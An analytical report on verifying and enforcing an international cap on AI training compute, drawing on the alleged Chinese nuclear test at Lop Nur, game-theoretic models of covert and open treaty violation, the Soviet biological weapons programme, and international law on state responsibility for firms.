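In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Both countries have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal.

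Eleven days later, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The body preparing to verify the treaty was much less certain. CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Its network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level, so it couldn't assess their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a wave pattern consistent with an explosion but could neither confirm nor refute the American claim, because earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good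 station has recorded them.

Decoupling makes the weak signal harder to interpret. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a US National Academies estimate that decoupling reduces the apparent size of an explosion in rock by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. A weak signal could therefore come from a well-hidden test or a small earthquake. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) adds that the network's data centre could have missed a larger event.

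The accusation also had a political use. Just before making it, DiNanno defended President Trump's order to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for American tests. The claim could be true even if the United States had this motive. But no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it by mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM.

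On 30 September, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The results could help with future cases, but they can't replace the on-site inspection that might have settled this one. The treaty allows these inspections only once it is in force.

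### Why governments delay or overstate

Publishing evidence may reveal how a government obtained it. The United States did not publicly identify Russia's 9M729 missile by name until late 2017, and Russia used the lack of detail to argue that there was nothing specific to answer. If a spy inside a secret data centre reported a forbidden run, publishing the report could get the spy killed and cut off further information. If the government withheld the report, foreign governments would see only the weaker evidence and be asked to trust the rest.

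Whether allies believe an accusation of cheating depends on the accuser's record. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using "yellow rain", a supposed toxin weapon, in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then struggled to show that the plant had made weapons. Roberts thinks such episodes led many allies to see American evidence as unreliable. But he adds that allies sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

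Allies may also have little at stake. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. Under a compute cap, a country that rents out data centres to the suspect, or buys its AI services, might want a great deal of proof before agreeing to sanctions. The accuser may have to act alone or wait for its allies to agree. NATO did not declare Russia in violation of the INF Treaty until December 2018, more than four years after the United States accused it.

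Disputes about evidence can become disputes about the treaty itself. Roberts describes opponents of arms control who treated every allegation of cheating as proof that arms control was foolish, and supporters who ignored allegations because they thought opponents had made them in bad faith. An administration that wants to keep a compute cap may therefore wait for better evidence before telling its legislature that chips are missing, while one that wants to leave the treaty may present the same missing chips as a proven violation.

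Even without domestic pressure, officials may fear that a public accusation would destroy an agreement that still limits most of what the rival does. They may prefer to raise the problem privately, as American officials did with Russia in 2013. Private talks can work, but they can also hide inaction. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed compliance confidentially in a joint commission, which one US defence secretary called "a diplomatic carpet" under which violations were swept. Waiting also makes a later accusation harder to believe, because others will ask why the government tolerated the violation for so long.

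### When better verification creates new doubts

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring of AI can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. This is weaker than a cap because it provides warning without stopping development. He assumes that both governments want that warning, but a government that expects a permanent lead may not.

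To check a declared run, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The same information could show how quickly the inspected country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even summary reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected country also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data in a few years, using better AI.

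Daley expects this to start a cycle. The inspected state fears spying and restricts the data, so the other side becomes less certain that the inspected state is complying. Domestic opponents use this uncertainty to demand stronger verification, but that would expose more secrets, which makes the inspected state even more reluctant. Opponents can also keep suggesting new ways the inspected state might cheat. In the test-ban debates, opponents assumed the conditions in which decoupling would work best, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to carry out.

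Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what information leaves the site. He cites an experiment that reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants both countries to test equipment together before they settle their negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the test-ban treaty, a pace that would be far too slow for AI.

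The cycle is plausible, but Daley supports it mainly with analogies, since nobody has yet monitored AI training under a treaty. The cycle also doesn't always prevent agreement. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections for decades but accepted them in the INF Treaty of 1987. Governments could also start with chip counts, which reveal much less than network taps, and add taps only if the counts left serious doubts.

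### Standards of proof, inspections and graduated responses

Parties could agree in advance how much evidence each response requires. A single standard for every response would work badly. In the earlier example with two signals, if either signal were enough, governments would catch 84 per cent of cheaters but wrongly suspect 19 per cent of honest states. If they required both, they would wrongly suspect only 1 per cent of honest states but catch only 36 per cent of cheaters. They could instead demand an inspection after either signal and impose sanctions only after both.

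Governments are unlikely to agree on the probability that a party has cheated, so a treaty would probably have to specify observable events that trigger a response. For example, it could require an inspection whenever a party can't account for 1,000 chips within 30 days. This would leave less room for argument and make it harder for opponents of a response to keep raising the standard of proof. But a cheater could stay below the threshold by diverting 900 chips at a time.

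A challenge inspection lets one party demand a visit to a site that it suspects. How useful this right is depends largely on who can block the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to vote for it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The chemical weapons rule is the best model for a compute cap, because a secret run may take only weeks. But even a strong right may go unused. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared losing face if inspectors found nothing, or facing a challenge in return.

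Another remedy is to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the response. Daley proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that compares records of chip use with other evidence and asks for access when they don't match. In the Lop Nur dispute, the CTBTO gave other governments an account of the data that came from neither Washington nor Beijing, and it stated clearly what the data couldn't show. Even good technical advice can't force a government to act, or stop one that is determined to. In 2003, the IAEA was right about Iraq's nuclear programme but could not prevent the war.

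Graduated responses let governments act before they are certain that a country has cheated. Daley suggests extra inspections and suspended market access as intermediate steps. These would avoid the problem Gambill saw in the Iran deal, where the only serious penalty was too severe for a small violation. Governments can also reverse the early steps if the suspicion proves false. But a patient violator can absorb each penalty and keep training, so every step needs a deadline after which the next one follows.

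These remedies work best together because inspections give the technical body better evidence and the agreed standards connect its findings to a response. With inspections alone, governments might learn a great deal about a violation and still have no plan for dealing with it, which was Iklé's complaint.

### When the violation is open

In a breakout, governments have clear evidence but very little time. Suppose 90 per cent of states starting a breakout would expel the inspectors, but only 0.5 per cent of honest states would. An expulsion would then raise a 5 per cent probability of cheating to 90 per cent in a day. Governments would also have less need to protect spies, because everyone could see the inspectors leaving.

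Political obstacles to a response would remain even if a state broke the cap openly. Allies might still refuse to pay for sanctions or risk a war, though they could no longer say that the facts were unclear. Officials would fear that a strong response might start a conflict, or that a weak one would let the training run finish. They would no longer fear that an accusation might wreck the agreement, since the violating state would already have wrecked it.

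A gradual response that suits ambiguous evidence may be too slow here. In the earlier example of a six-month breakout, governments had 18 weeks left to act. If they tried four measures in turn and gave each four weeks to work, they would have two weeks left when the last one failed. They would need to start several measures at once.

The parties could save more time by agreeing beforehand that some measures take effect automatically when a member expels inspectors. Suspending chip exports and cloud services would be suitable, because governments could quickly restore both if the state readmitted the inspectors and proved that it wasn't racing. An automatic attack would be reckless, since even an expulsion leaves some chance of a mistake. Governments could still agree on the conditions for using force and rehearse the decision, so they don't spend the first weeks of a breakout arguing about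 who has authority to decide.

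## Which route a state would choose

A state that wants to exceed a compute cap has to compare the chance that others will discover a secret project with the chance that they will stop or match an open one. It also has to consider the consequences of failure and whether success would be worth having. A simple model shows how these considerations interact. All its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI.

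### A simple decision model

Suppose a sneakout has to stay hidden for T months, and the risk of detection is λ (lambda) each month. If that risk stays constant, the chance that the project remains hidden until the end is:

s = exp(−λT)

The expression exp(−λT) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT. For small monthly risks, it gives nearly the same answer as the month-by-month calculation used earlier for covert preparation. At a risk of 3 per cent a month over 24 months, the chance that secrecy holds is about 49 per cent.

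A breakout succeeds if the state finishes before others stop or match it, which has probability p. If p is 30 per cent, a 24-month sneakout has better odds as long as its monthly risk, λ, is below about 5 per cent, the level at which it would also have a 30 per cent chance of success.

But the route with better odds may still be a bad choice, so the model needs four more terms.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
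|---|---|---|
| G | What the state gains from a finished model that works safely | 100 |
| q | The chance that the finished model causes a catastrophe | 10% |
| D | What the catastrophe would cost the cheater itself | 200 |
| L | The cost of failure, such as sanctions or air strikes | 40 for sneakout, 60 for breakout |

The value of finishing is V = (1 − q) × G − q × D, which is 70 here. The expected value of each route is then:

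Sneakout: s × V − (1 − s) × L

Breakout: p × V − (1 − p) × L

In this example, compliance is worth zero. A failed breakout is worse than a failed sneakout because an open race is more likely to provoke force. With p at 30 per cent, breakout is worth −21, so the state would rather comply than race openly. The value of sneakout depends on the risk of detection.

| Monthly detection risk | Chance that secrecy holds for 24 months | Value of sneakout | Best choice |
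|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 47 | Sneakout |
| 3% | 49% | 14 | Sneakout |
| 5% | 30% | −7 | Comply |
| 8% | 15% | −24 | Comply |

The state prefers compliance to sneakout once λ reaches about 4.2 per cent, although it prefers sneakout to breakout until λ reaches about 7.3 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter sneakout without making it almost certain to fail. But if they improve detection while breakout is attractive, they may push the state into an open race instead of back into compliance.

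The formula counts a project that stays hidden as a success, which is too generous if the hidden cluster is too small to matter. Rodriguez and Cox report that under Plan A, a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects. The formula also counts discovery as failure, although a state that is discovered late could leave the agreement and finish openly.

A constant detection risk is another simplification. Buying chips is probably riskier than running them, and the risk depends on the size of the site. Suppose a state could do the work with 10,000 hidden chips in 24 months or 20,000 in 12. If the larger site raised the monthly risk from 3 to 6 per cent, both sites would have the same chance of success. The larger site's chance would rise to 62 per cent if its monthly risk were 4 per cent, and fall to 30 per cent if it were 10 per cent. A careful cheater would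 therefore choose the largest site that doesn't look unusual from outside.

### How much detection is enough

A successful cheater gains some amount X over a compliant state, and a discovered one loses some amount Y. If other governments always respond to a violation they detect, the chance of detection must exceed X ÷ (X + Y) to deter cheating, by the same algebra as in the discussion of Iklé. In the example above, X is 70 and Y is 40, so detection must be at least 64 per cent likely over the life of the project.

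Gan reaches a much lower figure with the same logic. In his game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, before the cost of monitoring. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but only 1.0 if it is caught and the rival joins the race. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Over a 12-month secret advance, that is equivalent to a detection chance of about 3.2 per cent a month.

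The difference between 32 and 64 per cent comes entirely from the assumed payoffs. Gan assumes that countries value the agreement highly, so a cheater has more to lose. Neither figure is an estimate of what would deter a real government.

A detection rate high enough to deter cheating may still be too low to stop a country that cheats anyway. At Gan's threshold, such a country would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Holding that chance to 10 per cent would require a detection rate of about 19 per cent a month. A government that trusts its rival to weigh the risks rationally might accept Gan's threshold, but one that fears a reckless leader would want a rate closer to 19 per cent.

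The danger of catastrophe has two opposite effects, one of which is to make cheating less attractive. In the simple model, the value of finishing, V, falls to zero when the probability of catastrophe, q, reaches one-third, so the state would not want to finish even if success were certain. At a detection risk of 3 per cent a month, sneakout stops being worthwhile when q is just under 20 per cent.

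However, the same danger can make a rival unwilling to punish cheating. The usual response in Gan's game is to restart development, which creates a race between two countries. When he sets the risk of catastrophe in that race at 80 per cent, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and monitoring cannot deter the other side, however thorough it is. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race less dangerous. Governments that expect an AI race to be extremely dangerous would therefore need some other penalty, such as sanctions or sabotage.

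An open race may also be more dangerous than a secret project because more countries take part. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. With the other values from the simple model, finishing would be worth 40 at the lower risk and −20 at the higher. A state that accepted those figures might attempt a sneakout but would not want to win a contested race.

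### RAND's model of restraint

In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model how two rivals pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) choose between complying, racing openly and defecting covertly. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

The model has two stages. First, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. This could include registers of computing capacity, licences, facility audits and mandatory incident reporting. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

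The first stage matters because a government can't prove to a rival that its companies are obeying a limit if it doesn't know what they are doing. Oversight therefore makes a later promise more believable. It is also a burden, partly because it can expose sensitive information. Sytsma and Moon conclude that whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome. They suggest that the other side could ease that burden with technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms.

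Doubt about each other can keep two states from restraint even if both would prefer it. A state that expects its rival to stay opaque has little reason to make itself transparent, so each can end up confirming the other's suspicion.

They find that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because a state that expects to suffer from the disaster it might cause has a reason to hold back. This fear doesn't deter what they call purely positional defections, in which a state cheats to reach AGI first. The prospect of detection has to deter those.

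Detection becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI seems closer, because there is less time left to punish the cheater. Suppose cheating brings an immediate gain of 30, others have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it at once, and the penalty is 2 a month until AGI arrives. If AGI is 36 months away, the expected penalty is 36, which is more than the gain. If AGI is six months away, the expected penalty is only 6, so the state expects to gain by cheating even though the chance of detection is the same.

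This effect depends on what states believe, so a government could stop fearing punishment because of a mistaken forecast. The argument also assumes that AGI would put the cheater beyond the reach of sanctions. If other governments could still cut off its trade or chip supplies, the penalty would continue after AGI arrived. RAND recommends preparing measures that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand. One possibility is to reserve a share of the economic benefits for states that had complied, though a cheater with a decisive advantage might not need that share.

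A state's preferred route could also change as AGI gets closer. If the chance of detection is 3 per cent a month, cutting the remaining secret work from 24 months to 12 would raise the chance of finishing undetected from 49 to 70 per cent. But if an open race would take less than the eight weeks that other governments need to respond in the earlier example, it would be almost certain to succeed. A state might therefore work in secret for years and then do the last month of work openly.

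### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a state that secretly violated a treaty on a very large scale without ever leaving it. It helped negotiate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and took effect in March 1975. It then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. By most accounts, the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

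The Biological Weapons Convention allowed withdrawal after three months' notice, but the Soviet Union had little reason to use it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an open Soviet withdrawal might have led it to reconsider, while secret cheating left the American programme closed. The convention also had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

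In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A much fuller account of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then confronted the Soviet leadership in private. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

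The monthly detection risk depends on which of these events counts as detection. If the Sverdlovsk accident counts, detection took about four years, which suggests a risk of roughly 2 per cent a month. If only Pasechnik's defection counts, it took more than fourteen years, which suggests about 0.6 per cent. The model's 24-month project would stay secret about 61 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 87 per cent at the lower one. One case can't establish a general rate, but it shows that a huge workforce doesn't guarantee early exposure. Many employees knew only part of the programme's purpose, and those who knew more faced severe punishment for talking.

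The case also bears out Iklé's warning about detection without a response, because the Sverdlovsk accident led to no penalty that stopped the programme.

A secret AI project would probably be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons program. It would need a large power supply and chips from a handful of manufacturers, which a vaccine factory making biological weapons does not, and a compute cap would presumably have inspectors. Scher and colleagues also suggest that people in a covert AI project might become whistleblowers because they are worried about superintelligence themselves, whereas Soviet scientists seem to have had little fear that their work would kill their own families. If so, a more dangerous project would also be harder to keep secret. Governments could also offer whistleblowers money, although Scher and colleagues note that other states may see this as paying their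 citizens to betray them.

### Would states want to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to break them, while the rule of law would make American companies obey. They also think China is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, so it gains by slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to reject a treaty, deny China chips and know-how, and develop AI as fast as possible.

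Their evidence is mostly historical, drawn from China's record on trade agreements, German rearmament and poor Soviet compliance with arms control. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the last point better than the general claims in their article do. These cases show that states sometimes cheat when they expect to get away with it, so the likelihood of detection matters, but they don't establish that China has already decided to cheat on a compute cap. Being behind in AI doesn't show that a state will cheat either, because it could gain from limits that all sides observe if it would otherwise fall further behind.

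Other writers think that fear of AI could restrain both powers. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarizes a game-theoretic paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026). A missile mainly harms the enemy, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. If governments consider that danger great enough compared with the benefits of winning, they have a selfish reason to pause. The essay doesn't claim that governments already see the danger this way, and it says problems of trust and verification could still prevent a pause.

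*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, works out where the point might lie. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Let W be the value of winning with a safe AI and D the harm of losing control. If the rival holds back, a state gains by building only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D. The race therefore turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when q exceeds:

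W ÷ (W + D)

The threshold is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because that risk disappears if the rival actually holds back.

But confidence in the rival is hard to achieve. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that "breakout" would be too easy and that fear of a rival's breakout would push states to race. In the simple model, suppose a state sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is already cheating and will succeed, and that losing safely to the rival is worth −100. If the other figures stay the same, compliance is now worth −22 instead of zero. Breakout, at −21, is now slightly better, although the state is no more ambitious.

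*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a leading developer feels pressure to deploy early when it doesn't know how close its rival is, because waiting becomes less valuable. Reliable evidence that the rival is far behind removes that pressure and lets the leader put safety first. Monitoring can therefore prevent a breakout by reassuring a state that fears its rival is catching up, as well as by deterring a state that wants an advantage.

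A second reply to the argument from fear is that even if both powers considered AI very dangerous and so agreed on a lower cap, each would still gain by exceeding it slightly. Suppose a modest violation would bring a gain of 30 and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. With D still at 200, finishing would be worth about 25, so fear alone would not prevent it. This agrees with RAND's finding that fear deters some cheating but not all of it. Detection would be more effective, however, because the gain is smaller. With a penalty of 40, a 39 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter the violation.

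States may also keep promises out of honour or habit, even when they would gain by breaking them. But relying on this would be risky if neither side could see what the other was doing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A considered what would happen if both governments had an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence in secret. Refusing to use it would require each government to be much more convinced of the danger than it had been when it agreed to a verifiable deal.

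A state could also sabotage its rival, whether or not it complies with the cap. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. Adding destabilizing new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse, while adding accumulating risks of catastrophe could make cooperation possible. Frequent sabotage would make breakout less attractive, since rivals know where the declared data centres are. It would also give a state another reason to hide a backup.

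### Conditions that favour each route

The size of the declared stock mainly affects breakout. A state with a million chips in declared data centres can begin a very large run as soon as it expels the inspectors, so p is high. If the agreement has reduced that stock to a few thousand chips, an open race would be slow and a hidden cluster would add proportionally more. A large stock also gives a secret cheater more chips to divert, but inspectors are watching those chips.

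The openness of a society mainly affects λ. Journalists, courts, opposition politicians and employees who can change jobs make a secret harder to keep. An open society that wants to escape a limit therefore has more reason to withdraw openly. The United States did so with the ABM and INF treaties, although this doesn't show that the risk of exposure was the reason. A closed society can hide more, which is consistent with the Soviet case and with Acton's list of states caught cheating on nuclear commitments.

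The choice depends largely on how long a lead the state needs. If a rival has similar resources and starts racing as soon as it decides to respond, an open racer's head start roughly equals the rival's delay, which was eight weeks in the earlier example. A sneakout could build a lead of a year or more before the rival starts racing. A state that needs a long lead would therefore prefer sneakout, while one that could do something decisive with a two-month lead would find breakout more attractive.

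In Gan's results for two equally capable countries, whether an agreement holds depends heavily on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If merely passing the rival is enough, no finite amount of monitoring can deter a secret advance. His example agreement also fails if a six-month lead is decisive. It can hold for about the first year if the lead must be 12 months, and for nearly two years if it must be 18.

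The choice also depends on the type of agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning. An agreement that relies only on verification is easy to leave suddenly, but the other side can leave just as quickly once it notices, so the defector gains little. Stronger technical controls might prevent a sudden exit, but if a state secretly found a way around them, its rivals would remain restrained for longer.

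Alliances make both routes less attractive. A state that depends on allies for chips, bases or trade could lose that support if it raced openly or was caught deceiving them. An open racer loses some of this support even if it wins. The simple model includes such losses only after failure, so it slightly overstates the appeal of breakout.

The final table combines these conditions in three invented states. The value of finishing remains 70 and a secret project still takes 24 months.

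| State | Detection risk per month | Chance that breakout succeeds | Cost of a failed sneakout / breakout | Value of sneakout / breakout | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed society, small declared stock, few allies | 1.5% | 20% | 40 / 60 | 37 / −34 | Sneakout |
| Open society, large declared stock, few allies | 5% | 60% | 80 / 60 | −35 / 18 | Breakout |
| Open society, large declared stock, dependent on allies | 5% | 60% | 120 / 120 | −63 / −6 | Comply |

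The second and third states differ only in how much they would lose if they failed, but this is enough to make the second break out and the third comply. The third state would do better to race if its chance of winning an open race rose just from 60 to 64 per cent. The first state would need a much larger change to abandon secrecy. Even if it built up its declared stock, it would prefer breakout only once its chance of winning openly reached about 74 per cent.

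## Firms, deniability and state responsibility

A company that trains AI models is not a party to a treaty between states, so it has nothing to withdraw from. The cap binds it only through the laws its government passes to carry out the treaty. It can break out only by openly defying its regulator or by moving to a country that doesn't enforce the cap. It can also cheat in secret, but it can't classify the project or imprison employees who talk about it.

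### Which route a firm would prefer

Open defiance is much harder for a firm than for a state. A state that expels inspectors may have months before anyone can stop it, but a firm's own government can send the police or cut the power once it has legal authority. On the working figures used earlier, a firm with 100,000 H100s would pass a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, perhaps before a court could hear the case, but it would need a month to pass a cap of 10²⁶. Courts could still act against its managers and property afterward.

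Moving abroad avoids some of these problems. A firm would struggle to ship 100,000 chips out of the country unnoticed, but its engineers can fly abroad and copy a partly trained model to rented chips there. Spyware companies already do something similar. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that they systematically set up foreign subsidiaries to get around export controls. The Israeli company QuaDream used one to reach the European market. But an AI firm, unlike a spyware company, needs a large data centre, so it could do the same only where it could rent enough chips.

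A firm's staff, suppliers and auditors could each reveal a secret run. Engineers may become whistleblowers, and the chip seller or cloud provider knows roughly how much computing power the firm has. Auditors see the bills, but may not notice a small one. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, which could pass for ordinary research spending at a large laboratory but not at most start-ups. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, which would be hard to hide in any company's accounts.

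A firm also can't lose more than it owns. In the earlier calculation, detection had to be at least 64 per cent likely to deter a cheater that would gain 70 if undetected and lose 40 if caught. For a nearly bankrupt firm with only 10 to lose, it would have to be at least 88 per cent likely.

No firm has yet faced a binding international cap, so the preferences in the table are inferences from these incentives.

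| Kind of firm | Likely route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory with its own data centres | Lobby its government to raise the cap or leave the treaty; if it cheats, mislabel runs at declared sites | It has too much property at home to defy the regulator openly |
| Start-up that rents chips | Move abroad | It has few staff and little property to move |
| Firm close to bankruptcy | Secret run | It has little left to lose |
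| State-owned or politically favoured firm | Secret run | It expects officials to protect it |
| Cloud provider | Ask customers few questions | It earns money whatever the chips compute, and can blame the customer |

A favoured firm can also help a government cheat, because if inspectors find the run, the government can say that the firm acted alone. Whether this defence is legally valid depends on the rules of attribution, which determine when private conduct counts as an act of the state.

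### When a firm's conduct counts as the state's

The main rules are in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but did not turn them into a treaty. International courts still treat many of the rules as customary law.

A state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Private conduct is not normally attributable to the state, even if the person or company has its nationality. Four of the exceptions could apply to a training run.

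One ground for holding a state responsible is that a state organ took part. Organs include ministries, courts, the armed forces and local governments. Their official conduct counts as the state's even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them.

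If a provincial government secretly supplied power to a run forbidden by a compute cap, its help would be an act of the state even if the national government didn't know about it. This is a realistic risk, since some local governments in China under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry during the country's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s.

Another possibility is that the law has given the firm governmental powers. Under this rule, the firm acts for the state only when it uses those powers. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when those police use their powers, but not when it sells tickets. Similarly, a firm authorized to inspect other companies' data centres would act for the state if it certified a false chip count, but not if it trained its own model above the cap.

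Private conduct also counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the forbidden conduct itself, so owning the company is not sufficient. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. If a government used its shares to make a company's board approve a forbidden run, the run would count as the state's conduct.

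Finally, a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the continuing occupation became an act of Iran once the country's leaders approved it and decided to maintain it. Verbal approval is not normally enough, because the state must clearly accept the conduct as its own. A minister's praise for a firm's illegal model would not meet this test, but a government that took over the firm's unfinished training run and completed it probably would.

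### How much control is enough

International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for what the group does. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the contra rebels, but not for everything the contras did. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations, the court required proof that it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place.

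In the Tadić case of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organized armed groups. Under this test, a state must not only finance and equip the group but also help plan and supervise its operations, though it need not direct each one. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that the tribunal was deciding which rules of war applied in an individual's criminal trial, not whether a state was responsible.

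The ICJ returned to the question in the Bosnian Genocide case. Cassese (2007), who had been one of the Tadić judges, describes in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* how the court applied the effective control test to the killings at Srebrenica, rejected the overall control test and found that the genocide was not attributable to Serbia. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh argued in a dissent that overall control was more appropriate when a state and an armed group share a criminal aim (International Court of Justice, 2007).

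Suppose a government pays for a laboratory's data centre, appoints two of its directors and helps to plan its research, but nobody can show that an official ordered or directed the forbidden run. The run would count as private conduct under the effective control test. Other governments would have a better case for holding the state responsible under the overall control test, although a company is not obviously comparable to an armed group.

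The ICJ would probably apply effective control again. This helps a careful cheater, because a state running a secret programme would hide evidence of a specific order. But under the looser test, the many governments that fund and advise AI companies for legitimate reasons might have to answer for runs they knew nothing about.

### The duty to prevent

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to stop a firm. In the Tehran case, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy even before its leaders adopted the occupation. This duty, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but does not require it to succeed.

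In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide even though the genocide was not its own act. Once Serbia knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk, it should have used all means reasonably available to it. Under a similar rule for compute, a government could not excuse itself by choosing not to check its own electricity records.

A state's duty to prevent particular harms comes from treaties or customary law, not from the International Law Commission's articles. If a compute agreement forbade only its parties from exceeding the cap, a government could argue that it had no duty to police private firms. The agreement should therefore state this duty explicitly.

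A failure to prevent may also have milder consequences. The ICJ did not order Serbia to pay compensation for failing to prevent the genocide, because it was not certain that Serbia could have averted the killings. Causation would often be easier to prove for a run in a domestic data centre, since a government that knew about the run could have cut the power.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is much stricter. Under Article VI, reproduced in *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The appropriate state must also authorize and continually supervise private activities. IISL's *Responsibility in Space Law* concludes that this makes private conduct attributable to the state. Other governments don't have to prove that the state gave instructions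 or had control.

von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, traces the rule to a dispute between the superpowers in the 1950s and 1960s. The Soviet Union opposed any private activity in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. As a compromise, the treaty allowed private activity but made governments answer for it. According to SpaceNews, the treaty gives the US government both the right and the duty to approve private space activities, through licences or other means.

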